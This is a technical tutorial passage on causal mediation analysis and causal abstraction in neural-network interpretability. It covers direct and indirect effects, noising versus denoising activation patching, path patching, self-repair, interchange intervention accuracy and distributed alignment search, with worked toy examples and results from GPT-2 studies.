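### When the proportion mediated misleads

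The proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, can fail even without interaction. If Y = 2C − 1.5B and both variables again go from 0 to 1, the total effect is 0.5 and the indirect effect is 2, so the proportion mediated is 400%. If the bypass coefficient were −1.9, the proportion would be 2,000%, and at −2.1 it would be −2,000%. The concept adds 2 points in every case. The ratio changes so much because the total effect is close to zero.

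Mahale preregistered a plan to rank an AI agent's decisions by the size of the mediated effect relative to the total effect. A constructed example then showed that this ratio has no upper limit. When the direct effect (NDE) opposes the total effect (TE), the ratio equals 1 + |NDE|/|TE|, which in the example is 1 + 1.5/0.5 = 4. A decision could therefore rank high mainly because its direct and mediated effects nearly cancel. Mahale found that statisticians had described the problem decades earlier.

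Two papers use bounded measures instead. *On the Testing of complete causal mediation and its applications* (2025) divides the absolute indirect effect by the sum of the absolute direct and indirect effects, which gives 2/3.5, or 57%. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (2026) proposes a "degree of suppression", the proportion of the combined size of the two effects that cancels out. In the example, 1.5 points cancel on each side, which is 3 out of 3.5, or 86%. Together, these two figures describe the network much better than 400% does. But they don't settle how to treat an interaction. For the original toy model, the bounded share is still 83% with one two-way sum and 33% with the other.

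Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, treated out-of-range ratios as a sign of interaction. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The researchers altered a group of related input features and measured how far the compressed numbers moved. They then froze one layer of the encoder, the compressing half of the network, at its values for the unaltered input and measured the movement that remained. Their mediation ratio was

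(total movement − remaining movement) / total movement

They replaced any ratio below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, and used the fraction of ratios they replaced as their measure of "Nonlinear Interaction Strength". This fraction was zero in all 75 trained models, and they concluded that the encoders were close enough to linear for the decomposition to hold exactly.

The result does not support that conclusion. These encoders have no skip connections, so freezing any layer stops the whole change. The remaining movement is zero and the ratio is 1, no matter how non-linear the layers are. Roy and colleagues recognise that the architecture makes the ratios saturate near 1, but still take the absence of out-of-range ratios as evidence of near-linear behaviour.

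The linear model Y = 2C − 1.5B is a counterexample to their further claim that a perfectly linear model always gives a ratio between 0 and 1. The total movement is 0.5 and the movement with C frozen is 1.5, so the ratio is (0.5 − 1.5)/0.5 = −2. Their procedure would replace −2 with 0, so a concept that adds 2 points would appear to mediate nothing. It would also count this case as interaction, although the model has none. It would not count the original toy model, which has a ratio of 5/6, even though half of that model's total effect is interaction.

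A ratio within the range rules out very little. If it comes from signed effects, the direct effect neither opposes nor exceeds the total for that pair of inputs in that direction. But a concept acting alone could still have an effect opposite to the total. In Y = −C + B + 3CB, for example, the TIE is 2 out of a total of 3, or 67%, but the PIE is −1.

Ratios based on distances, like those in the autoencoder study, rule out even less because they discard the signs. A total effect of 0.5 and a direct effect of −0.4 would give a ratio of 0.2, even though the bypass opposes the total effect and the indirect effect is 0.9. A ratio of exactly 1 may only reflect the architecture, as in the network Rountree and colleagues built without a bypass, and it doesn't show how the effect divides among the individual concepts.

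### Where to count the interaction

Counting INT as part of the concepts' effect gives the TIE. The argument for this is that the interaction disappears if the concepts do not respond to the input. The weakness is that, in the switch example, this choice attributes the whole effect to the concepts even though an unnamed activation determines whether they affect the output.

Counting INT as part of the bypass's effect leaves only the PIE as the concepts' effect. An explanation that lists only concept values arguably deserves credit only for what those values do without help from unnamed activations. For an auditor, this choice is cautious only when INT is positive. In the backup example, the NDE is 1 and INT is −1, so the bypass's effect is zero and the concepts get credit for the whole effect.

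Another option is to give half of INT to each side. The toy model's concept would then get 3.5 points and its bypass 2.5. A network with the output Y = 3.5C + 2.5B would get the same split, even though its routes do not interact.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue for treating INT as a finding in its own right, although statistical analyses often treat it as a nuisance. They use three hypothetical medical examples to argue that it can carry clinical and biological information. The case is stronger for neural networks, where INT takes only one more forward pass. A large INT is also useful to a designer, because it means the effect of a concept score depends on unnamed activations.

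Reporting INT separately is therefore the best default. However, INT depends on two hybrid runs, either of which may put the network in an unrealistic state, and any erratic behaviour that results becomes part of INT. A large value shows that the effects do not add up across these four runs, but the routes may depend on each other less on ordinary inputs.

A report should give at least the TE, NDE, PIE and INT, together with the baseline and the output scale. From these, readers can calculate the TIE, the TDE and the results for the reverse direction. For a dataset, the report should give both the signed average INT and the average absolute INT, because switches on some pairs and backups on others can cancel in the signed average. If users can edit the concepts, it should also give the CDE at values they are likely to choose. Percentages are useful only when the NDE, PIE and INT have the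 same sign and the total effect is clearly larger than the noise. Even then, the report should give the concepts' share as a range, which is 33% to 83% for the toy model.

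## Which of these effects does activation patching measure?

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a network with its value from a run on another input. The hybrid passes described above are examples, with the concept layer as the part that changes. Interpretability researchers more often patch a single attention head or layer to find out whether it matters for some behaviour. They can patch in two directions, which measure different effects:

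- Noising puts baseline activations into a run on the changed input. The output lost is the total indirect effect (TIE).
- Denoising puts changed activations into a run on the baseline input. The output gained is the pure indirect effect (PIE).

In the toy model Y = 2C + B + 3CB, noising the concept therefore gives 5 and denoising it gives 2. The difference is the mediated interaction (INT), which only noising includes.

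The two names come from a common setup with a "clean" prompt, on which the model gives the answer under study, and a "corrupted" prompt, which lacks the information needed for that answer. The corrupted prompt is usually the baseline. But as the reversal in the previous section showed, a researcher who treats the clean prompt as the baseline can run the same noising experiment and correctly call the result the PIE of a change from clean to corrupted. A published patching result is therefore ambiguous unless we know which input was the baseline.

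### One name for two effects

"Natural indirect effect" can mean either the total or the pure indirect effect. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* that theirs is the total one, while Vig and colleagues' is the pure one. They tested whether language models distinguish sentences like "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from sentences like "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which leaves open whether Mia pushed one alone. They swapped one kind of verb phrase for the other, then restored selected neurons to their original values.

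*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses "activation patching" to mean a patch into a run on a "reference" input. The survey by Mueller and colleagues covers both directions with a general formula, the output of an ordinary run minus the output of the same run with one activation replaced.

| Study | Name used | Run that receives the patch | Source of the patched value | Equivalent here |
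|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Natural indirect effect | Original prompt ("nurse") | Changed prompt ("man") | PIE |
| Ban and colleagues | Natural indirect effect | Sentence with the new verb phrase | Original sentence | TIE |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Natural indirect effect | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | TIE, with the corrupted prompt as baseline |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Natural indirect effect | Reference input | Counterfactual input | PIE, with the reference input as baseline |
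| Mueller and colleagues | Indirect effect | Any input | Any other value | TIE for a patch from baseline into the changed run; minus the PIE for the opposite patch |

Patches that use zeros or averages give controlled effects, which are neither PIE nor TIE.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Ban and colleagues chose the TIE because, unlike the PIE, it always equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect (NDE). Vig and colleagues had used the PIE, and their results depended on the interaction being small.

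Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probability of "was screaming", which would describe the farmer, with that of "was caring", which would describe the nurse. The exposure was a change from "she" to "he", and the mediators were the attention weights, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier word. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "she" in the prompt and gave a head the weights it had used for "he". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "he" and kept the weights from "she".

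In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues matched the effect of patching all 144 heads by patching only 10. When they patched all the heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version of GPT-2 except the smallest. The two effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so non-linear.

They showed that this happens when the PIE and the TIE are equal, and compared the two for every head and sentence. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, so the two directions gave about the same result on average. But the line explained 78% of the variation, so some heads could still have sizeable interactions on some sentences.

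Individual neurons behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons summed to 4.0, while patching them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons strengthen one another's effects, but much of the gap may instead come from the output scale. Their measure is based on a ratio of two probabilities, and contributions that add in logits multiply in that ratio. An effect of 112.3 means that the ratio grew about 113-fold, which is an increase of 4.7 in logits. If many neurons had each contributed a small, independent part of that increase, their separate effects would have summed to about 4.7, close to the observed 4.0. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over sentences and neurons in successive layers carry some of the same information.

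Adding up the effects of individual concepts can miss nearly all of a concept layer's effect. Measuring the layer's effect requires patching all its concepts in one run.

### A task with a known circuit

The clearest evidence that the direction of patching matters comes from indirect object identification, the name-completion task mentioned earlier. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) scored GPT-2 small by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

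Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads that work in stages. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Some backup name movers take over the copying when researchers disable the main ones.

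Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads in both directions, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the clean prompt had a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt was the same sentence with three new, unrelated names. The table shows the average effects for four heads in the circuit. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | TIE (noising) |
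|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head, but the interaction cancels almost all of it, so the head ranks only 12th by TIE. L9H6 is a more extreme case. Its output raises the score by more than a point in the corrupted run, yet resetting it to baseline in the clean run also raises the score. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the model's performance.

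Denoising misses different heads. The S-inhibition head L8H6 has the largest TIE, 1.214, but ranks 133rd by PIE. All nine heads that detect the repetition are among the top 26 by TIE, but only L5H5 of these is among the top 26 by PIE. A likely reason is that the corrupted prompt does not contain "Mary", so the name movers cannot copy it even when they receive the signal to ignore the repeated name.

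When a concept layer's side channel acts as a switch, as in the previous section, a small PIE may likewise understate how much a concept matters on the original photograph.

### Interactions between groups

The circuit also interacts with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, resetting all 144 heads to their corrupted values lowered the score less than resetting only the 26 in the circuit. Resetting the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been reset. Those 118 heads therefore help the model while the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when it does not.

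If the circuit were a concept layer and the other heads its bypass, the bypass would appear to help in one direction and harm in the other. An NDE holds the concepts at baseline, so it would correspond to the −1.08 figure. A user who took this figure as the bypass's normal contribution would get both its size and its sign wrong.

A single head's INT does not identify which components the head interacts with. Four backup heads that behave like name movers had a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate what the main name movers do. But disabling the main name movers barely changed the effect of three of these heads. Another backup head, L10H2, had an INT close to zero, yet disabling the name movers raised its TIE from 0.05 to 0.31. Finding such relationships requires patching the suspected components together.

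When we patch one concept, all the other concepts count as part of its bypass, so its INT includes interactions between named concepts. Suppose a model without a side channel outputs 1 if both "yellow belly" and "black cap" are present and 0 otherwise, and both concepts change from absent to present. Denoising either concept alone has no effect, while noising either one has an effect of 1. Patching both together has an effect of 1 in either direction, because the interaction is now within the patched layer. When we patch the whole layer, INT therefore includes only interactions between the concepts and the bypass, which is what an auditor needs.

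Individual effects can also understate a group's effect in a language model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes the second year in a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17". When they removed what one feed-forward layer (a part of a transformer that processes each word position separately) contributed about the first year, the score fell by 0.374. Doing the same to the next feed-forward layer lowered it by 0.517. Removing both contributions lowered it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined (0.891), because each layer partly compensated for the loss of the other.

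### Why similar inputs give similar results

How closely the two directions agree varies with the task and the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost perfect agreement on a subject–verb agreement task, in which the model must match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The rank correlation between the heads' TIEs and PIEs was 0.996. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the heads in the same order. For indirect object identification with dissimilar prompts, the correlation was about 0.51. In GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15 on that task.

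A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the difference. Let δ_M be the change in the patched component's output when the input changes, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how much the effect of one change depends on another. The formula implies an upper limit:

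|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the region)

In the toy model, both changes have size 1 and the curvature is 3, so INT is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, half of the total effect of 6. If the concept and the bypass each move only from 0 to 0.5, INT falls to 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the total effect falls to 2.25, so INT's share drops from a half to a third. Smaller changes to the input therefore tend to bring the PIE and the TIE closer together.

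Dissimilar inputs can still produce a small interaction, because the output may be nearly linear between them. The limit also applies only to smooth functions, such as the operations in GPT-2. It does not apply to the many image classifiers that use functions with a sharp bend at zero.

INT is exactly zero in two cases that matter for concept layers, with or without smoothness:

- Either the concepts or the bypass do not change between the two inputs. A strict bottleneck model always meets this condition because it has no bypass.
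- The contributions of the concepts and the bypass simply add up. This is true of the logits in Steerling-8B, the language model whose last step is linear, if we patch its final hidden vector.

Noising and denoising give the same result in these cases, but they generally differ when a side channel selects a rule for using the concepts.

When a single head is patched, almost everything else in the network belongs to the bypass. Patching a whole concept layer makes δ_M larger but δ_B smaller, so the limit does not determine which of the two patches has the larger interaction. Recolouring one part of a bird should give a narrower range between PIE and TIE than using a photograph of another species. But choosing similar inputs only to reduce INT can hide part of the mechanism. The name-swapping prompts described earlier brought the two rankings close together but also hid heads that help detect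 the repetition.

### A variable that feeds both routes

Concepts and side channels usually draw on the same early layers. Suppose an early colour feature W feeds both the concept C and the bypass B in the toy model, so that C = W and B = W. Changing W from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 6. This increase is the total effect, and it doesn't show how much each route contributes. To isolate the concept route, we have to set W to 1 in the input to C and 0 in the input to B.

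Causal researchers call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it would need two conflicting values. No experiment on a patient can give one variable two values at once, but in a network we can compute W twice and send one result along each route.

Path patching does this for individual connections. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace their circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths. Their method copies each shared variable until every path has its own copy of the input. For example, a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a skip connection around each has four paths:

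Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run, all four copies of x are the same. Changing only x₃ shows the effect of the path through f₀ and then f₁.

Overwriting all the concepts in a concept layer already separates the two routes from the input. The overwritten values come from one input while the bypass still responds to the other, as if each route had its own copy of W. We need path patching to separate routes after the concept layer. In a transformer, for instance, later unnamed blocks may read the concepts and pass on a modified version. Ordinary patching includes this in the concepts' effect. A path patch can restrict the measurement to the direct connection between the concepts and the output.

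Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use path patching to test whether a chosen set of paths explains a behaviour. They keep the original input on the chosen paths, put another input on all the rest, and measure how far the output moves. If the chosen paths are those through the concept layer, this movement is the absolute NDE, with the original input as baseline. Their "proportion explained" is then

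1 − (average absolute NDE) / (average absolute total effect)

The explained share can fall below zero, since the natural direct effect can be larger than the total effect. In a two-layer language model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how models repeat a phrase from earlier in a text. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the behaviour and those in a refined version explained 48.6%, so a plausible verbal explanation can leave out more than half of the behaviour.

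Path patching does not remove the interaction. In the example with W, it still gives a PIE of 2 or a TIE of 5, depending on the direction, so a path-patching result needs the same label.

### When later components compensate

Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify L9H6 as one of three heads, called name movers, that make a large positive contribution to the right name. They replaced only the head's direct connection to the output and did not let other heads respond. In ordinary noising, later heads do respond, which can hide the head's contribution. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

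This is called self-repair, and part of it comes from the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one of these heads, describes them as heads that suppress copying. When the name movers are disabled, less copying takes place, so there is less for them to suppress. The study found that the two heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. This study is particularly relevant to concept layers because it replaced whole attention layers instead of single heads. In one example, replacing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the model's preferred word. Some later feed-forward layers also lowered that word's score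 less than they normally did.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They call what a head adds straight to the score of the correct next word its "direct effect". In mediation terms, this is part of the head's own effect, not part of the bypass. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and researchers replace its output with an unrelated one, the score should fall by about 0.5 if nothing else responds. If it falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

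Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Because the compensation varies this much, no fixed correction factor can recover a component's original contribution from a noising result.

Some of the compensation, possibly 30%, does not come from later heads or feed-forward layers. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, the change in the correct word's score is

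(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, because the 2% rescaling offsets 0.19 of the loss.

The same mechanism could amplify a bypass when we reset a concept layer. Setting the concepts to zero is especially risky because it can shrink the stream considerably. In one head that Rushing and Nanda chose as a clear example, replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the divisor on every word they examined, while replacing it with values from another text reduced the divisor on 91% of them. Concept values from a matched baseline input are therefore safer, though they do not rule out rescaling.

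Because NDE + TIE equals the total effect, any compensation that lowers the TIE raises the NDE by the same amount. A large NDE may partly reflect a backup that becomes active only when the concepts stay at baseline. Repeating the noising run with the later components and the final divisor frozen at their values from the ordinary run on the changed input can test for this. The difference between the two noising runs shows how much the rest of the network compensated. The frozen run is better for measuring how much the concepts contributed directly to the original answer. The unfrozen run shows what the model would have output if its concepts had not responded to the input.

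## What does causal abstraction test that mediation analysis does not?

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a concept layer, but it does not use the concepts' names. If we relabelled "yellow belly" as "webbed feet", the natural direct effect (NDE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE) would stay the same. Causal abstraction uses the names because a researcher first writes a small causal model of how the named variables should produce the output. The researcher then swaps values between inputs in both the causal model and the network, and checks whether the two outputs match.

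### Adding three numbers

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers with a hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The network always gives the right sum, but this doesn't show how it gets there. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third one separate, and then combines the two results. The test has four steps:

1. Propose a causal model. For the input (a, b, c), let S1 = a + b and w = c, with the output S1 + w.
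2. Align its variables with parts of the network. Suppose L3 corresponds to S1 and L1 to w, with L2 left over.
3. Swap a value between two inputs in both. On (1, 3, 5), S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S1 is 9 and the output is 15. Putting the second S1 into the run on the first input gives 9 + 5 = 14. In the network, record L3 on (4, 5, 6) and write it into the run on (1, 3, 5).
4. Compare the outputs. If the network also outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 plays the role of S1.

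Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. It takes a value from the run on one input, the source, and inserts it into the run on another, the base. In the network, this is ordinary activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a matching swap in the causal model, which predicts what the patched network should output.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use interchange intervention accuracy as a score. It is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output. To see how it works, take two networks that both output L1 + L3. Network A computes L3 = a + b and L1 = c, as the hypothesis says. Network B computes L3 = b + c and L1 = a. Both add perfectly, but they respond differently when we swap L3:

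| Base | Source | Causal model | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 3, 5) | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (2, 7, 6) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| (2, 7, 6) | (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 15 | 13 |

Network A scores 100% and network B scores 25%. Network B's one match is a coincidence, because the first and third numbers both differ by 1 between the two inputs. A reliable score therefore needs many varied pairs. If the base and the source were always the same input, the swaps would change nothing and both networks would score 100%, their ordinary accuracy.

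Mediation analysis also finds a difference between the networks. Changing the input from (1, 3, 5) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output by 6, and the PIE of L3 is 5 in network A and 3 in network B. Both measurements are correct, and only comparing them with the causal model's prediction of 5 shows that network B does not work as hypothesised.

The full definition of causal abstraction covers more than the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

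τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the causal model and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates the intervention into one on the causal model, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the causal model's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the causal model under it.

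In practice, the inputs determine most of the translation from activations to values. L3's activation on (4, 5, 6) stands for S1 = 9 because S1 is 9 on that input. If L3 had the same activation on (1, 3, 5), where S1 is 4, that activation would have to stand for both 9 and 4, and the abstraction would fail.

### Mediation as a three-variable chain

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe mediation analysis as a special case of causal abstraction. The causal model has three variables: the input, one hidden vector and the output. They merge all the neurons of the vector into a single variable and leave out the rest of the network. They don't translate the vector into a concept such as "yellow belly present", so the middle variable's value is the raw vector. Mediation analysis tests only whether this model needs an arrow straight from the input to the output, which would be a bypass.

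Their formulas for the direct and indirect effects differ between versions of the paper. The earlier version subtracts each hybrid run from the run on the changed input. In the journal version of 2025, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract the baseline run from each hybrid run. For the toy model Y = 2C + B + 3CB, which has a total effect (TE) of 6 and a mediated interaction (INT) of 3, the results are:

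| Version | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 (the TDE) | 5 (the TIE) | 9 = TE + INT |
| Journal, 2025 | 1 (the NDE) | 2 (the PIE) | 3 = TE − INT |

These are the two mismatched pairs from earlier, so neither adds up to the total effect unless the interaction is zero.

The change also affects the claim about complete mediation, which both versions define as an indirect effect equal to the total effect. The earlier version correctly states that mediation is complete if the model is a chain with no direct arrow. The journal version adds that this also holds in reverse, which is too strong for a single pair of inputs. In the earlier backup example, where either the concept or the bypass is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, the PIE equals the total effect. Mediation therefore counts as complete, even though the bypass alone would have produced the same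 output.

Reversing the two inputs exposes the bypass, because then the total effect is −1 and the PIE is 0. The equivalence does hold if mediation is complete for every pair of inputs in both directions, at least for concept values that some input produces. A bypass that matters only at other values, such as ones a user types in, would still go unnoticed.

### No bypass, but the wrong explanation

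In a network without skip connections or side channels, any full hidden layer mediates the whole effect, even if no one knows what its neurons represent. The hidden layers of networks A and B both have an NDE of zero, although the hypothesis about L3 is correct for only one of them.

The same can happen in a strict concept bottleneck. Suppose a bird classifier has two concepts, "yellow belly" and "black cap", and its designers explain that it outputs "goldfinch" when both are present. In the training photographs, the two features always occur together, and the network has learned to use only the cap. Its concept scores are perfectly accurate, its answers are correct, and its NDE is zero. Swapping one concept at a time between a goldfinch and a bird with neither feature gives:

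| Base | Concept swapped | Belly, cap after the swap | Explanation predicts | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | Belly | absent, present | other | goldfinch |
| Goldfinch | Cap | present, absent | other | other |
| Other bird | Belly | present, absent | other | other |
| Other bird | Cap | absent, present | other | goldfinch |

The interchange intervention accuracy is 50%. The explanation includes a concept that the network does not use, so a user who sets "yellow belly" to absent will see no change in the answer. Single-concept patching would also show that the belly has no effect, but only the causal model shows that it should have had one. The swaps create combinations that none of the photographs contain, so the mismatch affects edits and unusual birds more than everyday predictions.

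Swapping activations between inputs that agree on a concept can also reveal leakage. If the activation for "yellow belly" carries only belly colour, replacing it with the activation from another yellow-bellied bird should leave the output unchanged. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe it, a related method called causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout the network. For connections that the hypothesis includes, the replacements come from inputs that give the relevant variable the same value, and for all other connections they come from random inputs. The method then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

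Designers can also use the causal model during training. Interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab describes, adds swapped runs to the network's training data and labels them with the causal model's outputs. For the addition network, one example would be the input (1, 3, 5) with L3 taken from (4, 5, 6) and the label 14.

### A perfect score despite a large bypass

Interchange intervention accuracy can also miss a bypass that mediation analysis would find. Suppose a network chooses between "goldfinch" and "other" using the difference between their logits,

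Y = 10C + 9B

where the concept C and the bypass activation B are each either −1 or +1. The answer is "goldfinch" whenever Y is positive. Because 10 is larger than 9, the sign of Y always matches the sign of C. A causal model in which the concept alone determines the answer therefore predicts the result of every swap, and the score is 100%.

But changing both C and B from −1 to +1 raises Y from −19 to 19, a total effect of 38. The NDE is 18, so the bypass accounts for 47% of the change in the logit difference. When the concept is present, the probability of "goldfinch" is 73% with B at −1 and almost 100% with B at +1, so the bypass also affects what a user sees.

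The score does not detect the bypass because it compares only the final answers. Comparing logits would reveal it, since a causal model based on the concept alone predicts one value of Y for all inputs with C = +1, while the network gives 1 or 19. Causal abstraction allows such comparisons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list differences in logits and probabilities among the possible measures of agreement, but a study that reports only accuracy does not include them.

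The choice of input pairs can hide a bypass as well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies the language model Llama, defines causal abstraction as agreement on every pair in a given dataset. If the bypass has the same value on all those inputs, even comparing exact logits cannot detect it.

### Searching for a concept among many neurons

So far, each variable has had its own neuron. In an ordinary network, a concept is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Swapping whole neurons would then swap too much or too little.

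*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for new coordinates that separate the concept from everything else the activations encode. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) writes this as z = Qh, where h is the vector of activations and Q is a rotation. A few coordinates of z represent the concept. The method replaces those coordinates with their values from the source input, rotates the vector back, and runs the rest of the network.

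For example, suppose two neurons encode a concept in their sum and something else in their difference. Their activations are (1, 3) in the base run and (6, 2) in the source run. The sums are 4 and 8, and the base's second activation exceeds its first by 2. Replacing the base's sum with the source's while keeping this difference gives (3, 5). Neither neuron had its new value in either run, so no swap of whole neurons could have produced this result.

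To find the rotation Q, the researchers use the causal model to label many swaps with the correct output, then adjust Q by gradient descent until the patched network's outputs match the labels. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. The researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs. The original method requires them to choose how many coordinates a variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn this number too.

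Even a perfect alignment does not establish what a variable should be called. The original study found perfect alignments for two relations, whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. But the representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of the individual words, while the representation of equality could not be broken down similarly. The label "entailment" therefore described the representation's effect on the output accurately but its contents incompletely.

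### Can a flexible search fit any algorithm?

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
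- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Under these conditions, an unrestricted map can compute any variable of the algorithm from the activations, whether or not the network computes it, because the activations identify the input. The map can also turn a swapped value into an activation vector that yields the output the algorithm predicts, because some activation vector leads to each output.

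The researchers then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the scores for two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer contains the intermediate results. With a flexible non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The flexible map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

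The result was even clearer in language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name-completion task from the previous section and an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached almost perfect scores on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Scores with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

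A high score on an untrained network must come mainly from the map having learned the task, so running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network is a useful control. The theorem also has practical limits. For one algorithm on the object task, none of the maps scored much above 50%, probably because the non-linear map was too small. The learned map also scored poorly when the test sentences for the language models used names that were absent from training.

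Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments in philosophy that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm through a complicated map implements it in a minimal sense, because the map shows how to control the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict performance on altered tasks, such as a question about prices that switches to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

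This reply is consistent with the failure on new names, and researchers can test it. But it also implies that interchange intervention accuracy on familiar inputs is not enough to establish an explanation.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the search to linear maps does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". The model has an extra neuron, G, that encodes the subject's gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman"), but nothing in the model uses it. Another direction, N, controls the verb, and positive values produce "are".

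A linear change of coordinates can make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural, although the model has no such rule. Suppose the model represents the subject's number as N and its gender as G. N is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman", so the verb is "is" in either case, while G is −1 for one and +1 for the other. If we use G and N − G as the new coordinates and swap G from −1 to +1 while keeping N − G at its old value of 0, N has to rise to +1 and the verb becomes "are". Such a misleading result has been called a parasite feature.

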